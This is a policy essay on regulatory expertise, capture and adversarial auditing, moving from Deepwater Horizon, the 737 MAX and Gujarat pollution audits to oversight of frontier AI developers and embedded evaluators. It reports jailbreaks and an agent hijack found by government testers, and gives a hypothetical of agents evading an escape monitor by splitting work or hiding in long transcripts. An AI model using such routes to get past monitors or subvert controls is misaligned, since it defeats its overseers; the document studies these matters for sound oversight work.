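The agency had approved BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf. The plan listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the local wildlife to protect, and it named as an expert a scientist who had died several years earlier. Anyone who read the plan could have seen, without training in petroleum engineering, that BP had copied parts of it from somewhere else.

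The more dangerous problem took expertise to see. On 16 April, BP asked the agency to approve its procedure for temporarily closing the well. The crew would replace heavy drilling mud, whose weight helps hold back oil and gas, with much lighter seawater to an unusual depth before setting the last cement plug. Until that plug was set, the well would depend on the cement at the bottom and on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes. Before removing the mud, the crew needed to test whether the bottom cement was holding, and they misread the result. The agency's rules didn't require this test or explain how to interpret it.

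The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, according to an Interior Department review after the Deepwater Horizon spill. On the Pacific coast, it had one inspector for every five facilities. Almost half of the inspectors who answered the department's survey thought they lacked sufficient training. The presidential commission on the spill concluded, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Regulatory failures*, that even with resources and political support, MMS would have lacked people with the expertise to enforce stronger rules.

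The agency also used the wrong measures of safety. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the regulators had judged offshore safety mainly by injuries such as falls and blows from dropped objects (Insurance Journal, 2012). On the day of the blowout, managers from both companies were on the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury of this kind. The board thought it would have been better to track whether critical equipment was checked on time and how the crew had responded to earlier well problems. An inspector who understands the plant is more likely to know which measures to use.

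After the spill, the government split MMS into separate agencies for leasing, safety and revenue, and required operators to have safety management systems. But four years later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that both drillers and regulators still misunderstood the limits of blowout preventers, according to Bloomberg's Jim Polson. In April 2016, the board warned that the changes still did not give the regulator enough power to oversee the industry's safety efforts before an accident (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016).

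Britain's system would not necessarily have prevented the disaster. In December 2009 a Transocean crew working under an accepted safety case in the British North Sea came close to a blowout in similar circumstances. They closed the well in time, but Transocean didn't pass the lesson on effectively to the crew in the Gulf.

### What an inspector's judgment is worth

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that measured the value of local knowledge in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the rate of inspection at about half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

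The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The regulator mostly reserved serious punishment, such as closing a plant, for those that exceeded the limits by a wide margin. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on plants they suspected of such large violations. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest could expect as many as ten. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators.

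To work out what the inspectors' choices were worth, Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how the regulator picks its targets and how plants respond, using the experiment to estimate its key quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Yet the regulator's information about plants' pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. So even a badly informed inspector's hunches can be worth a good deal. (The three-to-one ratio comes from simulations, so it depends on the model as well as on the experiment.)

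Despite these findings, an AI regulator would need random checks to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions. But to find the most dangerous agent runs, it should itself choose which ones to check. It can do this well only if its staff know which tasks, training methods or gaps in monitoring tend to cause trouble.

Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, point out that the discretion officials need for targeting also exposes a regulator to pressure from interest groups. Companies can't influence a random selection by lobbying.

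### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator without enough experts can rely on the firm's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has authorized some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint many of these people individually, but from 2009, under a newer scheme, Boeing chose and managed them. By the time the 737 MAX entered service in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the scheme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 people.

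The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version acted only at high speed, when two different kinds of measurement both indicated an extreme manoeuvre, and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Faulty readings from a single sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly. Such readings led to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

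The FAA had left it to Boeing to judge how dangerous an MCAS malfunction would be and whether pilots would recognize it and respond within seconds, as Boeing's analysis assumed. It had at first kept the approval of MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing, after which FAA engineers no longer had to see the details. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had found the result catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA.

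The FAA knew that MCAS existed. But an international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had given the agency information about it in fragments, to groups that were not in contact with one another, so no one could easily put it together. If FAA engineers had worked through the hazard analysis themselves, they would have had a reason to ask what had changed since the previous version. Delegation therefore removed that reason as well as the power to approve.

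The FAA still decided how much training pilots needed, but it relied on outdated information. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed because it believed the software activated only in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had a good commercial reason to avoid more training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

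Delegation has a long and mostly good record in aviation, and a government that abolished it would probably get slower approvals by less knowledgeable people. Congress kept delegation in its December 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf, and barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical systems until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose changes to such systems. A regulator can delegate most of the calculations more safely than the choice of which assumptions to check, and it needs to know when the design changes.

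AI policy is moving towards delegation too, through private auditors and evaluators. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, examines proposals to model an AI regulator on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Technical experts would test the models and keep the methods up to date, and a federal agency would make the final decisions. He sees a legal problem as well as a staffing one. If a private body can keep a company out of the market, the US Constitution requires close government supervision, which brings back the delays the private body was meant to avoid. This is roughly what happened in stockbroking over 90 years. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure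 before the SEC had reviewed the case.

Frazier instead proposes several specialized private evaluators, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each answering to an agency that knows the field. Government would keep the power to punish and to block a release. This division of work is sensible, but the agencies would have to compare the evaluators and step in when one repeatedly missed serious risks. That would require staff who can recognize a missed risk, and Boeing's overseers had too few of them.

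### Capture and the need for insiders

People who know how an industry's systems fail have usually worked in that industry, and many will want to work there again. This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Officials may share the view of the firms' engineers about which risks are realistic, or avoid annoying a future employer, so capture can happen without bribery.

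The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that MMS inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to a football game from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Still, industry capture may not be the main explanation for Macondo. In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Carrigan argues that MMS gave priority to production largely because Congress and successive presidents wanted it to. If so, stricter rules on gifts and jobs would have improved the agency's ethics without making it much better at judging wells.

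Research on the "revolving door" between regulators and firms gives mixed results. deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies against the agency. These lawyers had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who stayed, perhaps to show their skill, though those in Washington showed some signs of leniency. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The prospect of a job can encourage an official to show toughness and skill or to quietly do a future employer a favour, and judging an AI safety plan offers opportunities for both.

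In *The Regulatory Review's Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes call for agencies to hire more computer scientists and AI researchers from companies and universities. Both work for Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. They want the expertise largely so that regulators will feel comfortable loosening rules that don't fit AI. They are right that lawyers alone can't do this work, but an agency could follow their advice, hire excellent engineers and use them mostly to speed up approvals.

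Movement between the two sides is common in AI. Since the Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, some of its authors have changed jobs and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The field is so small that a ban on hiring from developers would rule out many of a public body's best candidates. It is more practical to keep officials off cases involving a recent employer, have a second person review important findings, and require a waiting period before officials join a company they assessed. A waiting period makes the job less attractive, so the government may have to compensate officials for it.

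### The public bodies for AI

The public bodies with the most technical experience of AI models have the least legal power over developers. The staff and pay figures below are from 2025.

| Body | Staff and pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 people, of whom only some work on the safety of the most capable models; EU pay scales | Can demand documents and access to a model, and has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026 |
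| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; advertised salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000 | Voluntary |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small team in a federal standards agency; federal pay rules limit most salaries to under $200,000 | Voluntary |
| California Office of Emergency Services | The state's disaster agency, with AI as one duty among many | Receives incident reports and summaries; cannot demand the model |

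Britain pays its institute's researchers well by civil service standards, but in 2025 the leading American developers advertised base salaries above $300,000, excluding shares, for comparable research jobs. The institute has still attracted several senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can compete for at least some staff, though it probably can't outbid the companies for many.

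These bodies have already found flaws that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws seemed useless at first because of OpenAI's other protections. But when CAISI's staff combined them with a trick that misled the AI model, they could take control of the agent's computer session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that the British and American teams had found ways around its safeguards against weapons advice, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of the system.

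The British institute has also measured how hard such safeguards are to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reported a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's refusals, in every system the institute had tested. For two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. No single developer could have published this comparison, because none has that kind of access to its competitors' systems.

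In both of the September cases, the company had agreed to the tests and announced the results after fixing the problem. A flaw that a developer disputed or couldn't fix would be less likely to appear in a blog post. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the testers much more access than an ordinary customer gets, including versions of models with some safeguards removed. The auditing experiment with a planted objective showed that this difference matters. But a company that grants such access voluntarily can give less of it next time, or give it too late to affect a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that, months after leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models, most had not given the British institute access before release.

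CAISI has also published test results that the developer had not requested. In September 2025 it tested the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government presented the evaluation as part of its competition with China, so the choice of DeepSeek was hardly neutral, but other researchers can repeat the tests on the same models, which they can't do when a company keeps a model on its own servers.

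Only the EU's AI Office combines technical staff with a legal right to inspect developers' models. It can request a developer's documentation and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. These powers are much stronger than those MMS's inspectors failed to use well, but they suit an investigation better than continuous supervision. The AI Act's provision on evaluations doesn't give officials a standing right to monitor a training run, and a developer could dispute whether they may examine an internal model that it never intends to sell.

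California's Office of Emergency Services has the opposite problem. It receives summaries about internal models that the AI Office might never see, but it can't test the claims in them. Its experience is mainly in responding to fires, floods and earthquakes. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for not requiring approval before release, and notes that from 2027 the office will publish anonymized summaries of incident reports. These summaries could help outsiders spot patterns. But if a developer's quarterly summary covers cyberattacks and weapons and leaves out what its agents did during training, someone in the office has to notice the omission and know what to ask for.

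## Reviewers whose task is to find faults

A developer is unlikely to point out what its quarterly summary leaves out, so someone else has to look for the omissions. Adversarial review is review by people who have both the job and the incentive to find what is wrong with a safety claim. Officials can do it, but governments have few experts of their own, and most proposals for AI rely on private auditors or researchers.

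An outside reviewer whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to please it. A reviewer who sees only what the firm selects may never see the worst problem. And a reviewer whose job is to confirm that the work is sound may not look very hard for faults. Fixing one of these weaknesses doesn't fix the others. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, signed off the reports without reading them, so better access would not have helped.

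### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo and colleagues also studied government inspections, shows how much it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure the pollutants in their air and waste water every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the regulator licensed the auditors and could strike them off, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

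Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different system for two years. Their sample had 473 plants. They chose about half at random for the new system, and the others went on hiring auditors as before. At the chosen plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
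- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of real measurements and left a modest profit.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings came close to the back-checks.

The researchers also had technicians take readings at plants under the old system. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the technicians' readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors simply wrote down a number that would pass.

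Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured in the researchers' own survey, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a truthful report because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators.

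The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the results, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Central payment may have helped by making the auditor independent of the plant, or just because the fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements. Back-checks might have worked almost as well if the plants had kept paying. The extra pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that technicians might recheck their work. A government that copies only the random assignment can't count on the same results.

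In the Illinois audits, the AI developer selects and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that caused the trouble in the old Gujarat system. Illinois sensibly bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to write a report the client will like.

Gujarat is an imperfect guide to AI auditing. Its auditors were mostly obscure firms with little reputation to lose, whereas a well-known AI evaluator could be ruined if it were caught whitewashing even once. A technician can also remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether a model is safe. The closest substitute for a back-check would be to have a second team repeat some of the first team's tests, or to plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because it needs a pool of interchangeable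 auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

### Which auditors report more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed a much larger set of audits, nearly 17,000, but did not run an experiment. The auditors checked factories that supply international companies for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer if one of them had audited the same factory before, if the team had less experience or training, and if the team was all male.

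Nobody repeated these audits, so the study can't show which reports were accurate. A longer list of violations might come from a more careful team or a fussier one. Customers might also send their best auditors to the factories they trust least. But the results on payment agree with those of the experiment in Gujarat.

The result on repeat visits suggests that familiarity makes auditors less willing to report faults, or less likely to notice them, even though returning auditors know the factory better and should find more. A rule that replaced the whole team each year would lose useful knowledge, but replacing some of its members each time might keep most of it.

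This can happen even when an auditor is honest. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked volunteers representing either the buyer or the seller of a company to estimate its value. The estimates leaned towards the interest of the volunteer's own side, even when the volunteers gave them privately and had a clear incentive to be accurate. The volunteers apparently believed their biased figures. If so, threatening to punish auditors for lying will prevent only some of this bias, because many of them won't think they are lying.

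### Writing the case against

Even a well-paid reviewer with full access can miss faults if the task is to check an argument somebody else built. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. An engineer assigned to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

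The bias can also spread to the reviewer. A safety case presents a series of claims, with evidence for each. A reviewer who checks whether the evidence supports each claim may never think of a hazard that the case omits.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack, whereas test results alone are harder to challenge. Britain's offshore assessors found many faults by challenging such arguments. Leveson's objection, which rests mainly on psychology and past accidents, shows that a safety case is risky when the people using it already believe the system is safe, but not that another kind of document would work better.

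One remedy is to keep the safety case but have someone argue against it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask the writers of a safety case to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. A critic can develop these doubts into a counter-case, a separate argument that the system is not safe. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen similarly suggest that the people making decisions about an AI system hear both a safety case and a "risk case", much as a court hears two sides.

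Suppose a developer claims that its automated monitor will catch an agent that tries to break out of its restricted environment, because the monitor caught 98 of 100 planted attempts. A reviewer assigned to write a counter-case might point out that the same three employees wrote all 100 attempts, that two agents could divide the work so that neither looks suspicious, and that the monitor skips the middle of very long transcripts. The developer can test each of these objections. A reviewer told only to verify the figure of 98 would have no reason to raise them.

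Psychologists have found some support for the idea. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people evaluate research on the death penalty. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result made them noticeably less biased, while telling them to be fair and unbiased had little effect. However, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers reported in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups thought better when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. A counter-case is therefore probably worth more from a sceptic than from a colleague assigned to write one. These were brief laboratory exercises, and nobody seems to have tested whether counter-cases prevent accidents.

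### What an audit of an AI developer can rule out

An AI developer can truthfully say that outsiders have reviewed its model whether they spent a week sending it messages or months reading its code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can tell such reviews apart. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

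| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a clean result can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information that the company provides | Mainly that a particular system has the properties claimed for it | Yes. It matches the best existing practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More on non-public information and less on the company's statements | Something about the company's risks as a whole, though deception could still go unnoticed | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
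| AAL-3 | On fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems and procedures | More about the whole company, but still not that it is free of serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | On as little trust as possible | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

So no audit possible today would reliably expose a developer trying to deceive its auditor. A clean result at AAL-1 or AAL-2 always depends partly on the developer's good faith.

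Honest companies can also pass an audit that misses the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about one part of it. For example, the auditor may find that the public chatbot is well controlled, while employees use an experimental version with much wider permissions. A filter that worked on the day of the audit may be weaker a month later. A company may protect its public product but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

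For this reason they want auditors to examine the company, including its computing hardware. This is particularly useful for overseeing training, because an auditor who tallies how a company's chips were used can notice a large training run that nobody mentioned. If the company can't explain how its chips were used, that suggests poor control at best.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They consider it urgent to find alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, and they propose a public body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron. This body would serve some of the same functions as the back-checks in Gujarat.

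The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organizations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from greater demand for evaluations. But they acknowledge that developers take part voluntarily and influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They add that most assessments cover a single point in time, and that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

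### What developers have promised outsiders

The developers' own policies commit them to very little outside review. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

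Outside checks were among the companies' weak points. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for outsiders to verify that their defences against theft were good enough, and each scored just 25%. On outside checks of safeguards against misuse, only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored as much as 25%, and both left the check to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

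These scores measure only what companies have promised in writing, so a company could allow outsiders to publish freely and still get zero. The benchmark is also based largely on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a company that manages risk in an unfamiliar way may have lost marks unfairly. But in California a framework is binding, and an outsider can't hold a company to a commitment that isn't in it.

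As it stood in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the top scorer, provided for an outside review about once a year. The review would focus on whether the company had followed its main procedures, not on the substance of the outcomes. Like the Illinois audits, it would probably miss means-ends decoupling.

Anthropic has since changed this, at least in part, by rewriting the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a risk report's section on the risk that AI will automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's own research had also shown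 that people answer such questions unreliably. A check of procedures would not have produced these criticisms, which concern the report's substance.

The reviewers had fairly good access for this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave them a draft of its internal review of the report and answered more than two dozen questions.

Outside review of this kind is still not routine. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. In November METR published a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment caused some alarm in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry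 it won't be enough* (2026). So outsiders now sometimes examine the results as well as the procedures.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the July 2026 Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and six in the end. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, the team could have checked more of the agents' work themselves.

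At almost the same time, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They worked from 21 July to 11 August and had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, so three weeks of looking for faults was enough to find some that OpenAI's own staff had missed. But they used OpenAI's devices, had an escort on site, could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

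In September the companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed evaluators who would work inside the company with access comparable to its own risk teams', and who could publish what they found. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive material but not to remove findings for being unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the offer and spoke of "employee-like access".

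OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes. These are the main terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may use | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would show it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff; six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material |
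| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redaction of confidential material |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating are any good | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their written reasoning, and selected tests; six weeks from early December | Its findings on released models only, after redaction |
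| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, through its own interpretability software | Some lessons; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

At least two of the four are unpaid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organization nor its staff will accept money for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access to models. This is better than Gujarat's old arrangement, but the evaluators still aren't fully independent, because they depend on OpenAI for access they can't buy elsewhere. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, which OpenAI can refuse.

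thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping engineers debug a training run is a different job from telling the public what went wrong.

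OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, and can reject someone over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. Those are legitimate reasons, since a stranger with access to unreleased models could do real damage. But the approval also gives OpenAI a chance to keep out an awkward critic.

The rules on talking to employees are stricter. NPR reports that if someone who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a problem is unlikely to accept those terms. The evaluators also can't publish what they learn from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

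Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what reviewers have missed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can get no more done than one with no documents.

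OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has therefore not yet done what Altman promised, although it has gone further than the law requires.

The agreements do improve on the summer's terms in one important respect. Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests for access that OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. METR had managed something similar in the spring, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing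 important to its conclusions. METR had weaker rights in July, which shows how much still depends on each negotiation.

The wording of the tasks matters too. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo Research to assess, among them that training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo describes the same work as finding out whether these things happen. If Apollo finds nothing, OpenAI can cite the result to support its claims, but that support will be only as strong as Apollo's attempts to disprove them. The reports should therefore describe those attempts in detail.

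As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Illinois audits will check this, while METR, Apollo and Transluce will focus more on whether the safeguards work. An outsider could be reasonably confident in a developer's process only after both kinds of review.

Chiodo worries that evaluators who spend a long time inside a company, where they have a desk and go to the Friday drinks, will find it hard to criticize people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory auditors who reported less on return visits give this worry some support. But six days were too few for the Hugging Face investigation, so rotating some of the evaluators every few months and having people outside the company read their drafts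 would be better than keeping every visit short.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to let evaluators publish everything. A training method can be worth billions, and the same evaluators work with several competitors. CNA reports that companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A detailed list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would also help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including a later AI model if the list ended up in its training data.

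These are reasons to limit who reads a finding, but they don't show that the company should decide which findings the public may read. Other industries let auditors see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of a team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict agreement, and that the full report could go to the board and in some cases to a regulator. The complete version of Transluce's findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful, but the planned recipients don't include a regulator.

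The other restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the finding is general and would be of little help to a competitor. Because the summaries that developers send to the states are also confidential, the public would learn least about the stage when models are used only internally, even though outside evaluators can contribute most then.

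### What testers can't do

Some critics accept that outside testing is valuable but doubt that it will change much. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization, and used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her view that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote in September also warns that companies could capture their evaluators and that costly audit rules could protect large developers from smaller competitors.

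OpenAI's agreements support her main point. If Transluce disagrees with the company about access or redactions, it can take the matter to executives and then to the board's safety committee. The published terms do not require OpenAI to fix a problem Transluce finds, or to delay a model because of it. After the summer's test of its monitoring, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

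In Gujarat, truthful audits led the dirtiest plants to clean up, partly because the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close a plant.

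## Consequences when the process fails

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that ignores its own safety framework risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The law does not let California close the company, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting plant. Whether the penalty is enough to deter violations depends on how much it costs to follow the framework and how likely anyone is to notice a violation.

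Let C be the extra cost of carrying out a process properly instead of only producing its documents, minus whatever the firm itself gains from doing it well. Let p be the chance that someone discovers and proves that the process is empty. Let L be everything the firm then loses, including fines, lawsuits, customers and time. A firm that cares only about money will do the process properly only if

C < p × L

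This follows from Coglianese and Lazer's point about expected penalties. Here p is the chance that someone detects an empty process, not the chance that someone notices a missing document, which is usually far higher.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will read a sample of transcripts from every training run. Writing and publishing the framework costs $200,000, and employing people to read the transcripts costs $20 million a year. Anyone can check online whether the company has published a framework, so it will publish one. An official would need the company's logs or a whistleblower to discover that nobody reads the transcripts. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the company can expect to save money by breaking the promise unless discovery would cost it more than $1 billion. A bigger fine for failing to publish wouldn't change this.

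### What the law charges for an empty process

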